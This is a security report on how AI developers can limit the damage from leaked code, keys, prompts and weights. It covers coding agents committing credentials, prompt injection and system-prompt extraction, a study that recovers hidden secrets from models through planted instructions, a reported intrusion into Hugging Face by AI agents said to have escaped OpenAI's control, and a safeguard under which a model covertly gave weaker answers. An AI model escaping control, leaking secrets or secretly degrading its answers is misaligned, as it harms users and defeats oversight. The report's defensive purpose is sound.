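# Leak-resilient design for AI developers: credentials, access and the separation of training systems from released software

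## What can leak from an AI developer

Leak-resilient design is an approach to computer security for organisations that expect some of their internal code and configuration to leak eventually. These organisations arrange their systems so that outsiders gain little from what they read, rather than relying on secrecy alone. Companies that develop AI models have more reason than most to work this way because a single set of files can hold the whole product of a very expensive training run, while staff and coding agents (AI systems that read, write and run code, often with a developer's own access) keep publishing software built close to those files.

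A leak happens when a mistake or theft lets outsiders read internal material. An AI developer keeps many kinds of this material in different places, so it helps to follow one model from its first lines of code to a user's laptop.

### From research code to a user's machine

Researchers write programs that define a model's structure, prepare its data and run its training. They keep these programs in a repository, which stores the files and a record of every change to them. Each recorded change is called a commit. This history is useful to engineers but makes security harder, because a line deleted in one commit can still be read in earlier ones. Many companies keep their repositories on GitHub, a hosting service where a repository can be private or public. Alongside the code are configuration files, which specify where a program finds its data, how many chips it uses and how large a correction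 it makes at each step of training.

Some of this text contains valuable algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods, settings and findings that make training cheaper or models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the same hardware becomes nearly three times as effective each year (2 to the power 12/8 is about 2.8). Repositories hold only part of this know-how. A training recipe may exist in code, in an internal document and in the memories of the people who devised it, and a thief can target any of the three.

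The code then runs on a training cluster, which consists of thousands of specialised chips with storage attached. To read training data or record results, a program on the cluster has to prove its identity to other systems using a piece of data called a credential. One common type is an API key, a long string of characters that a program sends with each request to a service's API (application programming interface, the channel through which one program uses another). A token is a similar string, which a service often issues after a login and then accepts in place of the password. With most keys and tokens, the service checks only that the string is valid, so anyone with a copy can act as the owner. Clusters also produce logs, which are running records of what each program did. These tend to contain internal addresses, scraps of data and occasionally a credential.

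Training produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Somebody who copies the weights avoids that cost. They need only chips to run the model and knowledge of its structure, which they may be able to work out from the weights. The estimated cost of running a model at the time was under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of text), or about 750 words. Many of a model's safeguards are also in the weights, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could remove them and redistribute an unrestricted version. The size of frontier weights helps the defender somewhat, because a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice than a page of code.

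Developers can store model weights separately from code. In July 2026, outside researchers from the start-up Hacktron reached OpenAI's main repository. It holds algorithmic secrets but no weights, according to people Zhang (2026) cites second-hand in *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库*.

The build pipeline is the automated system that turns source code into a released package. It fetches the code, adds outside libraries, runs tests, bundles the result and uploads it. For programs that run on servers, the bundle is usually a container image, which holds the program and everything it needs to run. The image can also include unrelated files left in the build folder. To publish software, the pipeline needs credentials, and anyone who obtains them can send users software in the developer's name.

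To serve the model, the developer copies the weights, its most valuable files, onto machines that answer users' requests, where they are more exposed. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that training tends to run on uniform, purpose-built clusters under tight control, whereas serving is spread across rented chips, shared data centres and many locations, with the same weights in place for millions of requests. The serving software also adds a system prompt, the standing instructions that a product gives its model before the user's first message. It may also log what users type, which can include passwords and anything else they paste in. Outside suppliers can also hold user data. After a security incident at the analytics supplier Mixpanel, OpenAI had to tell customers that the affected data included approximate locations, browser details and user IDs.

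A patient user can take apart anything inside an app or command-line tool on their own machine, so whatever the build pipeline puts there is effectively public.

### Leak, intrusion and extraction

News reports use "breach" for several different events. One is a plain leak, in which material gets out but nobody outside has acted within the developer's systems. In March 2026, for example, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its coding tool, Claude Code. The company said the leak involved no credentials or customer data (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*).

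In an intrusion, an attacker acts inside the systems, reading files, running programs or changing code. Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for others, suffered an intrusion in July 2026, and the attacker reached internal datasets and credentials. Zhang reports that the attacker was a group of AI agents that had escaped OpenAI's control. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said it had revoked and replaced the affected credentials, started a wider replacement as a precaution, and tightened the controls on its clusters. Unlike readers of a leak, intruders can also alter code and models. *AI Integrity* (2026) classes stealing weights as a loss of confidentiality and planting a backdoor in a model as a loss of integrity.

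In extraction, an outsider uses the model through its public interface, as any customer does, and collects enough output to train an imitation, a technique known as distillation. This requires no leak or break-in. The output can include material the developer did not mean to show. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw that researchers at Xint reported in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses a long conversation so that it can continue. The flaw let them move reasoning traces (the working a model writes out on the way to an answer) from one model to another, which could make a rival cheaper to distil. Careful handling of credentials does little to prevent extraction, which mostly calls for other defences.

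The categories sometimes overlap, as the public record on model weights shows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Yet RAND had already counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Both can be true if "theft" means breaking in. In the better-known case, Meta had given its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody posted it online.

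An outsider most often gets from the first kind of event to the second by using a credential in the leaked text. This happened in 2026 to Together AI, a company that runs openly available models for paying customers. It had collected samples of customers' prompts for testing, mostly on four days in June and July, and stored them in a private repository on Hugging Face. A coding agent working on one of the company's public GitHub repositories then committed a credential that revealed nothing in itself but gave access to the private repository. An outsider found it and downloaded the samples before the company reversed the commit, according to *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026). The outsider then searched the prompts for secrets that customers had typed in and tried to use those too, according to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed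 stored prompt samples*.

A chain like this can extend into the build pipeline. In a case from October 2026, somebody leaked a master key for LiteLLM, a gateway program that passes requests to many AI models, and nobody revoked it. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that attackers used the key to steal GitHub tokens and then published a malicious release on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The release stole more credentials from the machines that installed it.

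### Leak resilience and leak prevention

Leak prevention tries to make leaks rarer through code review, release checks and scanners that search for credentials. A developer is leak-resilient if a leak of its code or configuration gives outsiders little further access and little lasting advantage. Resilience is meant to reduce the average damage per leak, while prevention is meant to reduce the number of leaks, and expected damage is the product of the two.

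The second matters because the first is hard to reduce to zero. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's staff and agents make 1,000 commits a day to public repositories, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of exposing a credential. The chance of at least one exposure over a year is still about 31%. The security company Wiz searched GitHub for secrets belonging to companies on the Forbes AI 50 list and found some at 65% of those with a presence there, SecurityWeek reports. That figure measures how common leaks are more than how bad they are, since it includes a company whether its key opened a test account or everything it owned. At least one leak was serious. A single token left in a deleted copy of a repository exposed nearly 1,000 private models, according to SC Media's *Study: AI firms prevalently expose verified secrets*, which does not name the company.

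Resilience requires dividing up systems and access, which slows people down. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect restricting know-how to hurt productivity more than restricting weights, because know-how passes through conversations and documents that people need for their daily work. Resilience also doesn't replace prevention, since some leaks do their harm as soon as somebody reads them.

### What sets the damage

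The harm from a leak depends on what the leaked text itself reveals, how long any credential in it works, what that credential gives access to, and what the developer can undo.

The usefulness of leaked material depends partly on who obtains it. Anyone with the hardware to run a model can use its weights immediately. A training recipe is useful only to a group with the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, but it may be worth more to them than any one model because it can improve every model they train afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues draw this contrast, and add that some methods stay valuable for years while others lose their value within weeks as rivals make the same discovery. Much of a typical codebase is routine code from which a competitor would learn very little.

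A credential's lifetime matters because outsiders need time to find and try it. A key that expires before outsiders see it gives them no access. The LiteLLM key did damage because it still worked after it leaked.

A credential's reach is everything an attacker can get to from it, directly or in steps, and the steps are easy to underestimate. Together AI's credential directly opened a private store of test samples, but it also led to any working password that a customer had pasted into a prompt.

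The service that issued a leaked key can disable it if someone reports the leak, but nobody can disable a copied document or set of model weights. The security researcher Silas Cutler runs a project that scans the internet for exposed API keys and reports them to their issuers. Consumer Reports' *KeyDrop Scans The Web for Publicly Exposed API Keys* puts the number in public view at tens of thousands.

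### One leak, two designs

A developer might release a command-line tool with an internal settings file that the build pipeline copied into the package by mistake. The file could contain the tool's system prompt, the name of an unannounced model and the address of a storage server.

In a careless design, the released package also contains a storage key. An engineer created the key two years ago for the training cluster, gave it no expiry date and let it read and write everything in the company's only storage account, because that was the quickest way to get a job running. A stranger unpacks the tool that evening, finds the key and uses it to access the training data, the logs and the weights. The stranger spends the weekend copying the weights. One of the logs holds a token for the public package index, which the stranger uses to publish an altered version of the tool. On Monday the company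 withdraws both packages and revokes the key and the token. By then the stranger has the weights and several thousand users have installed the altered version.

Suppose the pipeline makes the same mistake with the same file at a company with a careful design. The file contains no permanent key, because programs at this company request a credential when they need one, and each credential works for fifteen minutes on a single folder. If leftover debugging output put one of these credentials in the file anyway, it would have expired by the time the stranger opened the package. Even a live one would have reached only a folder of test files, since the pipeline that builds the tool has no access to training storage. The address in the file doesn't respond to connections from outside the company. On Monday the engineers withdraw the package, check the server's records for failed attempts and fix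 the packaging rule. Competitors now know the name of the next model and can read the system prompt, and the company can't take either back.

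## What must stay secret and what can safely be known

The careful company in that example lost little besides a settings file, because nothing important depended on keeping the file secret. This design approach comes from military cryptography, where an enemy who captured a codebook could read every message encoded with it.

### From army ciphers to computer systems

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, set out six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883). The French army was using a code dictionary, which replaces words and phrases with numbers or groups of letters. Everyone who exchanged messages needed a copy, and the enemy could obtain any copy. During Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard had stolen the French commander Suchet's cipher and used it to help the Spanish retake two towns.

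Some of the six requirements, such as portability and suitability for the telegraph, were uncontroversial. Two others matter here. The system must not need secrecy, so that the enemy can capture it without causing trouble. The key, a short piece of information that sets the cipher for one group of correspondents, must be easy to memorise and change. Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean hiding the tables, dictionaries and machines. He was concerned about capture rather than dishonest clerks, because he thought a system in many hands was at risk in every battle that any of those people fought in. He wanted the army to teach its method openly in military schools and let neighbouring countries copy it.

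In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the mathematician Claude Shannon also assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used". He conceded that a codebreaker often doesn't know it, but gave two reasons for the assumption. First, an unknown design works like a slightly longer key. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has 26! possible keys (about 4 × 10²⁶), or 88 bits, where each bit doubles the number of possibilities. If the codebreaker also has to work out which of three types of cipher is in use, that adds at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Adding two random bits to the key would help more than hiding the design. Second, the assumption is pessimistic and therefore safe, and it is realistic in the long run because people eventually discover how a system works.

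The computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder applied the idea to software in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), calling it "open design". Levchenko (2017) reproduces the passage in the lecture slides *Principles*. A protection should depend on keeping specific keys or passwords secret, not on hiding how it works, because keys and passwords are easier to guard. Reviewers can then examine the mechanism without endangering it, and sceptical users can check for themselves that it is good enough. Saltzer and Schroeder added that nobody could realistically keep a widely distributed system secret.

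In *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, Petitcolas gives the modern definition: security must lie only in the choice of keys, and designers should assume that everything else is public knowledge. They can assume this without having to publish the design.

### The argument and its premises

Applied to a company's code, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Code that many people hold eventually becomes known to outsiders.
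2. A protection that depends on hidden code fails when outsiders learn the code.
3. A company can replace a key cheaply, but not a design.
4. So protection should depend on keys.

Code that many people can read does leak, as Anthropic and OpenAI both found in 2026. But nobody reports on the repositories that stay private, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often leaks happen. We can compare code and keys with more confidence. If 2,000 people can read a repository, five can read a key, and each person is equally likely to leak what they can read, then the code is about 400 times more likely to leak in any given week.

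Protections that rely on hidden code fail once the code is known if nothing else backs them up. For example, if an internal control page has an unguessable address and no password, anyone who reads the address in leaked code can use the page. If the page also requires a login, the leak removes only a small obstacle, because an intruder still has to log in. Protections that rely only on secrecy can also fail without a leak, because a flaw exists whether or not its owner hides it, and somebody may find it by experiment. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) makes this point about software vulnerabilities generally.

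The weakest premise is that keys are easy to replace. Kerckhoffs himself called the freedom to change keys essential, but also a deceptive advantage that an army would be wrong to count on during a long campaign. *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, the preface to a reprint of his article, describes this requirement as the one that modern readers often forget. The leaked LiteLLM master key was replaceable, but nobody replaced it. The effort required depends on how a company stores its keys. If every program fetches a key from one place, changing it may take a minute; if engineers have pasted it into a hundred files, they have to find them all first. Replacing a key also doesn't protect anything that somebody has already read with the old one.

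A company can rewrite its code as well as change its keys, and coding agents have made rewriting easier. But the new code goes to the same 2,000 people, so it is soon as exposed to leaks as the old code was. Changing keys is still an easier way to restore secrecy than rewriting code, provided the company has set up its systems so that it can change them.

The conclusion follows for anything that has a key. Much of what an AI developer wants to protect doesn't have one.

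### Locks and the things behind them

In Kerckhoffs's case, the cipher was a tool for protecting a valuable message. An AI developer's most valuable information often looks like a design. A training recipe, for instance, describes how to build something. But the recipe corresponds to the message, not the cipher, so open design doesn't require publishing it. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the system that stores the recipe should remain secure even if everyone knows how that system works.

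Hall and colleagues say explicitly that their approach doesn't require disclosing every detail. They give the example of NIST, the US standards agency, which chooses cryptographic algorithms through competitions in which every entrant must publish a full description. Companies then use the winning algorithms in products whose wider design they keep secret.

Whether a secret can be replaced matters more for leaks. If an outsider reads an API key or a password, its owner can issue a new one that makes the old one worthless. No one can do the same for model weights, a training method that a rival has understood, or the health details that a customer typed into a chatbot.

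Some secrets fall between these. A developer uses a signing key to mark a release as authentic. Generating a new key takes moments, but users' machines are already set up to accept the old one, and each needs an update. Banks and agencies have used US Social Security numbers as a sort of password, although the government rarely issues anyone a second number.

Developers protect replaceable secrets mainly by making them quick to replace and limiting what each key can do. Those measures can't undo the leak of an irreplaceable secret, so the developer has to limit who can read it and how many copies exist. For model weights, this mainly means storing them separately and restricting how they can leave that storage.

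### System prompts

The system prompt is a good test of the principle because many developers have tried to hide theirs, with poor results. OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues common software security flaws, says in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* that developers should not treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control.

In one of OWASP's examples, the prompt for a bank's chatbot sets a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. If only the model enforces the limit, a customer can try prompt injection, which means writing text that gets a model to ignore its instructions. A customer who has read the prompt knows which instruction to attack. If the bank's server rejects transfers above the limit, the prompt reveals only a number the customer could have found by attempting a few transfers. OWASP argues that attackers can work out most of a prompt's rules by using the product. It advises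 developers to keep credentials and permission structures out of the prompt, and to enforce permissions in ordinary software that they can audit. Where an agent's tasks need different levels of access, the developer should use several agents, each with only the access its task needs.

An experiment in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) supports keeping secrets out of the text a model reads, even if the model refuses to repeat them. The researchers gave eight commercial models a number and told them never to reveal it. All eight refused every direct request, 160 in total. The researchers then sent harmless, unrelated prompts. A model told to hide a number tends to avoid it, which slightly shifts its other output. To detect this shift, the researchers trained a small language model on answers given when the secret was known to them, then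 tested it on secrets it had not seen.

The method recovered every two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also recovered 82% of four-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6, where a random guess has a one-in-10,000 chance of being right. A longer, more detailed confidentiality instruction made secrets easier to recover. In one comparison on the same model, accuracy per digit rose from 5% with a terse instruction to 64% with a wordy one.

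The attack requires knowing the secret's length and depends on an instruction that singles out the protected value. Two of the eight models leaked nothing useful when the secret had four or more digits. With eight digits, the best result was 41% of digits correct, compared with 10% from guessing, so this method would not recover a typical API key of several dozen characters. But Fairoze and colleagues also tested an attacker who plants instructions that make the model encode the secret in some feature of its answer. Against an assistant built on Claude Opus 4.6, this attacker recovered the first digit of a Social Security number in 97.1% of trials and the other eight digits in 76.5% of those, or the whole number in about 74% of trials.

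Some developers publish their prompts. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) describes how Anthropic posts the core prompts for its Claude apps, along with older versions, so that anyone can compare them. Anthropic doesn't publish the prompt for Claude Code or the blocks of text that the apps add for particular features, but these don't stay hidden for long. When Willison asked the Claude Fable 5.1 model about a tool that the published prompt no longer mentioned, its reply described the rules for the tool and listed several other unpublished blocks.

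Other users have coaxed models into reciting their whole system prompts. A public GitHub repository collects these prompts, and more than 55,000 users had bookmarked it by the time Analytics Vidhya published *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt*. The repository soon had a copy of the Fable 5.1 prompt too, which Breunig (2026) links to in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*. Breunig reads successive prompts for clues to product decisions, and exposing those clues is a modest loss for the developer.

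Letting users read a chatbot's prompt helps them catch bad instructions once they are live, but only internal controls can stop an employee from adding them. In February 2025 an xAI employee instructed the company's chatbot, Grok, to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users found the instruction because xAI had left the prompt visible, and the company removed it, Fortune (2025) reported. In May somebody bypassed xAI's review process and changed the prompt again. The company then promised to publish every version on GitHub and tighten its checks, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

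### Filters that work better unseen

The principle is harder to apply to misuse filters. Many developers run a classifier, a program that sorts requests into acceptable and suspect ones, and someone who knows exactly how it decides can write requests that get past it. The same is true of filters on training data, which are meant to catch examples that an attacker has planted to give the model a hidden behaviour. *AI Integrity* recommends keeping the workings of those filters confidential to make it harder for attackers to refine their poisoned data.

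A filter has no key in Kerckhoffs's sense, and the closest equivalent is the classifier's learned settings, which the developer can change by retraining, with some effort. The filter's protection therefore depends partly on secrecy, and the main question is how much of it does.

Anthropic tried relying more heavily on secrecy in June 2026. The system card for Claude Fable 5, a 319-page safety document, disclosed a new restriction on help with developing frontier AI models. According to the passage quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), the restriction covered work such as pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and chip design. When the system detected such a request, the model would give a deliberately weaker answer without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to *Anthropic walks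 back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Researchers objected within hours, and within about a day the company said it would make the restriction visible by openly sending flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's explanation, reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, closely follows the standard argument for obscurity. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. An invisible one could be narrower, with fewer false alarms, and ready sooner. The company concluded that this had been the wrong trade-off. Much of the harm fell on legitimate users, who could not tell whether a safeguard had caused a poor answer. WinBuzzer (2026) adds that hidden weakening could distort researchers' evaluations of the model.

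Anthropic stopped hiding whether the classifier has acted on a given request, but it still hides how the classifier decides. An evader can learn something about how it decides from every visible refusal, and enough rephrased attempts will reveal a good part of its boundary. A developer should therefore expect the rules of a public filter to leak slowly through use, and plan to keep changing them.

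WinBuzzer describes the same restriction as a defence against distillation, although the system card passage is about helping people build training systems. Actual defences against distillation face a similar difficulty. If a developer investigates any account that sends more than 10,000 requests a day, a copier who learns the threshold can open twenty accounts and send 9,000 from each. The developer would do better to inspect a new random selection of accounts each day, because a copier who knew the whole procedure still wouldn't know which accounts were being inspected. The selection works like a key, in that it must stay secret even if the procedure is known, but it helps only against copying that inspection can detect.

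### Ideas that leak without code

An outsider can do harm just by reading an algorithmic secret. Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where staff discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report. Executives told staff that April but did not tell the public or the FBI, and the story came out more than a year later. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and was probably a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

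It is hard to say how much OpenAI lost. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reports a belief that the breach exposed no training data, algorithms or results. That can be consistent with the theft of design details if staff were discussing methods in general terms, without pasting in code. OpenAI later told Fox Business that it had found and fixed the underlying security problem (*Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*). The fix keeps later intruders out of the forum, but the first intruder still knows whatever they learned there.

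The barrier around the build systems seems to have held, but it didn't protect the ideas, because they also appeared in the conversation. An engineer can explain in two paragraphs why a training run failed and what fixed it, and a competent rival may need nothing more. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times in 2024 that theft of her company's designs would probably not greatly harm society. She was talking about the models of that time, and more about public danger than commercial loss.

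Trade secret law offers a partial remedy. Companies often protect algorithms as trade secrets, but information that is already known or easy to discover does not qualify, as *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. A developer could lose this protection by publishing its methods in the name of open design, or through a leak that spreads widely enough. Defensive practice is also limited. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says the security of algorithmic secrets is probably more neglected than the security of model weights, and lists as an open research question what can be done to limit the spread of these secrets after release. A year later, *AI Integrity* still described the field as significantly underdeveloped.

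### What obscurity buys

If two systems are equally well built, the one with a secret design is harder to attack because attackers must first learn how it works. Hall and colleagues grant this. In a footnote on the page Levchenko reproduces, Saltzer and Schroeder record an objection from people used to military security. These critics accepted that a mechanism shouldn't depend on attackers' ignorance, but some still wanted its design kept secret because that makes a break-in more expensive and, above all, riskier. An intruder who doesn't know which server holds the weights has to search for it, and each wrong guess may set off an alarm. An online article also titled *Kerckhoffs' Principle* describes how British codebreakers attacking the German Enigma machine during the war were held up because they didn't know how its keyboard connected to its rotors.

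Nobody knows in advance how long the delay will last. Some of Kerckhoffs's contemporaries argued that a cipher need only resist for three or four hours, since battlefield orders soon go out of date. Kerckhoffs replied that some messages matter for much longer, such as a besieged commander's letter to the army coming to relieve the town. Once the enemy had solved one message, they could also read every other message in the same key.

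Delaying disclosure of a flaw is most useful when someone uses the time to fix it. Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's developer privately and wait before publishing, so that a fix can come first. When a company leaves a known flaw in place because its code is private, the secrecy has no such purpose or end date, and the company also misses the outside reviewers who might have found the next flaw. But Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's caution that open code is safer only if people study it and its developers fix bugs promptly.

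A developer can reasonably keep its code private and still design as though everyone had read it. To test the design, it can suppose that the whole repository has appeared online and list what a stranger could then do. If the stranger could log in, change something or fetch more data, the developer has been relying on obscurity and needs a proper control there. If the stranger could only read the contents, the developer can consider how valuable they are and whether they needed to be in that repository.

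The table below applies this to the main things an AI developer holds.

| Asset | Can the developer replace it after a leak? | Protection that follows |
|---|---|---|
| API keys, tokens, passwords | Yes, if it knows every place that uses them | Keep them out of code and prompts; limit their powers; make replacement fast |
| Signing keys | Yes, but users' machines must learn to trust the new one | Let very few systems use them; prepare the changeover in advance |
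| Access-control code, internal addresses | Only slowly, and the new version may leak too | Assume outsiders know them; require a credential for every access |
| System prompts | Yes, but users can extract the new text | Write them as if for publication; enforce permissions elsewhere |
| Rules of misuse and anti-distillation filters | Partly, by retraining or changing thresholds | Keep details private for delay; vary them; expect users to probe them |
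| Algorithmic secrets | No; their value fades as rivals catch up | Limit who can read them, including in chats and documents |
| Model weights | No; a stolen copy keeps working | Keep few copies, on systems separate from code and releases |
| Customers' prompts and personal data | No | Collect less, delete sooner and restrict access |

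## Secrets written into code and configuration

Many of the keys that a company would have to replace after a leak are written directly into its programs, because that is the easiest way to get a program working. Security engineers call these keys hard-coded secrets. Anyone who reads the program can use them, including a colleague, an intruder or a stranger who has unpacked a released app.

### What counts as hard-coded

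The standard definition is *CWE-798* in MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws. It covers any product that contains credentials, such as a password or a cryptographic key, and describes two variants. In the inbound variant, the product checks the password a user enters against one that its programmers wrote into it. Every copy then has the same password, and customers usually can't change it without altering the program. The Stuxnet worm exploited such a password in an industrial control system.

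In the outbound variant, the program contains a credential for logging in to another system. MITRE's example is a line of Java that connects to a database as the user "scott" with the password "tiger". Compiling the program doesn't hide either word, because a standard Java tool will print both from the compiled file. An AI developer's leaked keys are mostly outbound ones, for cloud storage, databases and model services.

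Two of the entry's examples are configuration files with no program code, so "hard-coded" is a slightly misleading name. The test that matters for a leak is whether someone who copies the files can log in without finding anything else, and it helps with several less obvious cases.

Many programs load their keys at start-up from an environment file, usually named .env, which is a plain list of settings stored beside the code. Developers normally tell Git, the program that records versions of their code, to ignore this file, so that copies of the repository don't contain the keys. If somebody commits the file anyway, or a build tool includes it in a package, anyone with a copy of that repository or package has the keys, just as if they had been written into the code.

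A notebook, the format in which many researchers write and run code, saves the results of each step along with the code. Even if an engineer correctly has the code fetch its key from outside the notebook, printing the key to check that it loaded leaves a copy in the saved output. The research behind Wiz's *Exposure Report* found keys belonging to LangChain, which makes software for building AI applications, in notebooks, environment files and Python code.

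Container images can also retain secrets that were deleted during the build. An image is a stack of layers, roughly one for each build step. If the third step copies in a key file and the fifth deletes it, the finished program can't access the file, but anyone who downloads the image can still extract it from the third layer. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), an annual count of exposed credentials, found secrets in 18% of the images it scanned on servers left open to the internet.

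Many coding agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and the file that lists these connections often contains a key for each one. Wiz found a key to a high-tier account at the voice company ElevenLabs in such a file. The design of these tools encourages this. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, the programs that give agents access to a tool. It found that 88% need credentials and 53% rely on fixed keys or tokens, while only 8.5% use OAuth, a standard under which the user logs in and the program receives a limited token. According to GitGuardian, popular setup guides tell users to put the key directly in the file.

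Encrypting a secret protects it only if the decryption key is stored somewhere else. MITRE advises developers to keep credentials in an encrypted file outside the code and to protect the key to that file. It lists a real case in which a drive encryption product's own programs contained the keys to its encrypted settings, so anyone with the product had both. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, studied skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that people share to extend an agent's abilities. One skill contained a secret in Base64, which gives even weaker protection because it only rewrites data in plain letters and digits, and any computer can reverse it without a key.

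### Why deleting a key does not remove it

A deleted key is the hardest to spot by eye, because the current version of the code looks clean. The key survives because of how Git stores its history. Git gives every commit an identifier, a kind of fingerprint calculated from the commit's contents and the previous commit's identifier.

1. An engineer commits a settings file with a key in it and uploads this commit, A, to a shared repository.
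2. The next day the engineer notices, deletes the line and uploads a new commit, B. Git adds a clean snapshot of the file and records A as B's parent. It doesn't alter A.
3. Anyone who copies the repository gets both commits, because Git copies the whole history by default. One command displays the file as it was in A.
4. To get rid of the key, the engineer has to replace A with a cleaned version. The new contents produce a new identifier, which changes B's identifier and that of every commit after it. The team has to overwrite the shared history and discard all its old copies, since a colleague who merges and uploads work from an old copy can bring the key back.
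5. The rewrite affects only that repository. Copies that outsiders have already made still contain A.

GitHub users can make their own copies, called forks, of other people's repositories. Chen and colleagues reported the hard-coded credentials they found, and most of the developers fixed their repositories, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent forks. Deleting a fork doesn't reliably remove the secrets either, since Wiz recovered some from deleted forks.

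The security company Apiiro measured the same effect in November 2026, when it searched public GitHub for a settings file that Claude Code creates. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that 734 secrets in 509 repositories existed only in older versions, usually because somebody had deleted the file. Another 211 forks carried the same secrets as the repositories they came from. Apiiro advises replacing every credential the file has ever held before cleaning up the history.

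Keys also get copied to several places on a machine before anyone publishes them. Late in 2025, malware called Shai-Hulud 2 collected secrets from thousands of developers' machines and build servers. GitGuardian analysed the secrets taken from 6,943 of these machines and found that each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, including start-up scripts, build outputs and tool caches. Deleting the copy in the repository may therefore leave about seven others.

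### Counting exposed secrets

The usual historical baseline is an academic study, *How Bad Can It Git?* (Meli, McNiece and Reaves, 2019). It looked for keys with distinctive formats in new files on public GitHub over nearly six months, and in a snapshot of 13% of GitHub's open-source repositories. It found them in more than 100,000 repositories, with thousands of new keys appearing every day.

GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, or about 78,000 a day. This count isn't directly comparable with the earlier figure, because GitGuardian looks for many more types of key and also for ordinary passwords. The number of public commits on GitHub also grew, from 514 million in 2019 to 1.94 billion in 2025.

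The 2025 total was 34% higher than the year before, the largest annual rise GitGuardian has recorded, mainly because people, and increasingly agents, wrote far more code. The number of commits rose by 43%, so secrets per commit fell by about 6%. GitGuardian says a GitHub feature that blocks uploads containing keys it recognises helped hold the rate down.

GitGuardian, Wiz, Truffle Security and Apiiro all sell products that find exposed secrets, so they have a commercial interest in high counts. Their counts aren't necessarily wrong, but they depend on what each company calls a secret, how it treats duplicates and whether it tests that a key works. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) calls GitGuardian's figure for 2024 "a vendor measurement, not a census". GitGuardian originally put that figure at 23.8 million, but lowered it to about 21 million after improving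 its filter for false alarms and reprocessing the older data. The better filter removed about a tenth of the total, which suggests roughly how precise such numbers are. Comparisons between years in one series are safer than the totals because each year is counted the same way.

Secrets for AI services rose faster than the rest, by 81% to 1,275,105. They included 113,000 keys for DeepSeek, a Chinese model developer. GitGuardian added 105 detectors during the year, many of them for AI services, so part of the rise may come from better detection. It also found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files, and 2,117 of those secrets worked when it tried them. Some of the others had probably expired or belonged to systems that an outsider can't test.

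GitGuardian found at least one hard-coded secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, against 5.6% of public ones. The internal figure matters more to a company planning for a leak, because those are the repositories an intruder would read. GitGuardian attributes the gap to developers being less careful when they think nobody outside can see their code. Size and age could also explain some of it, since public GitHub has millions of small, short-lived projects and a company's internal repositories are likely to have longer histories. If a thief copied ten internal repositories and each had an independent 32.2% chance of containing a secret, the chance of getting at least one would be 98%. The real chance is somewhat lower because one team's repositories tend to resemble each other, but a company would be unwise to assume that a stolen codebase contains no secrets.

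Searching code also misses many secrets. In 28% of the incidents GitGuardian recorded at companies, the secret appeared only in chat, ticketing or document systems, where people paste keys while trying to fix urgent problems.

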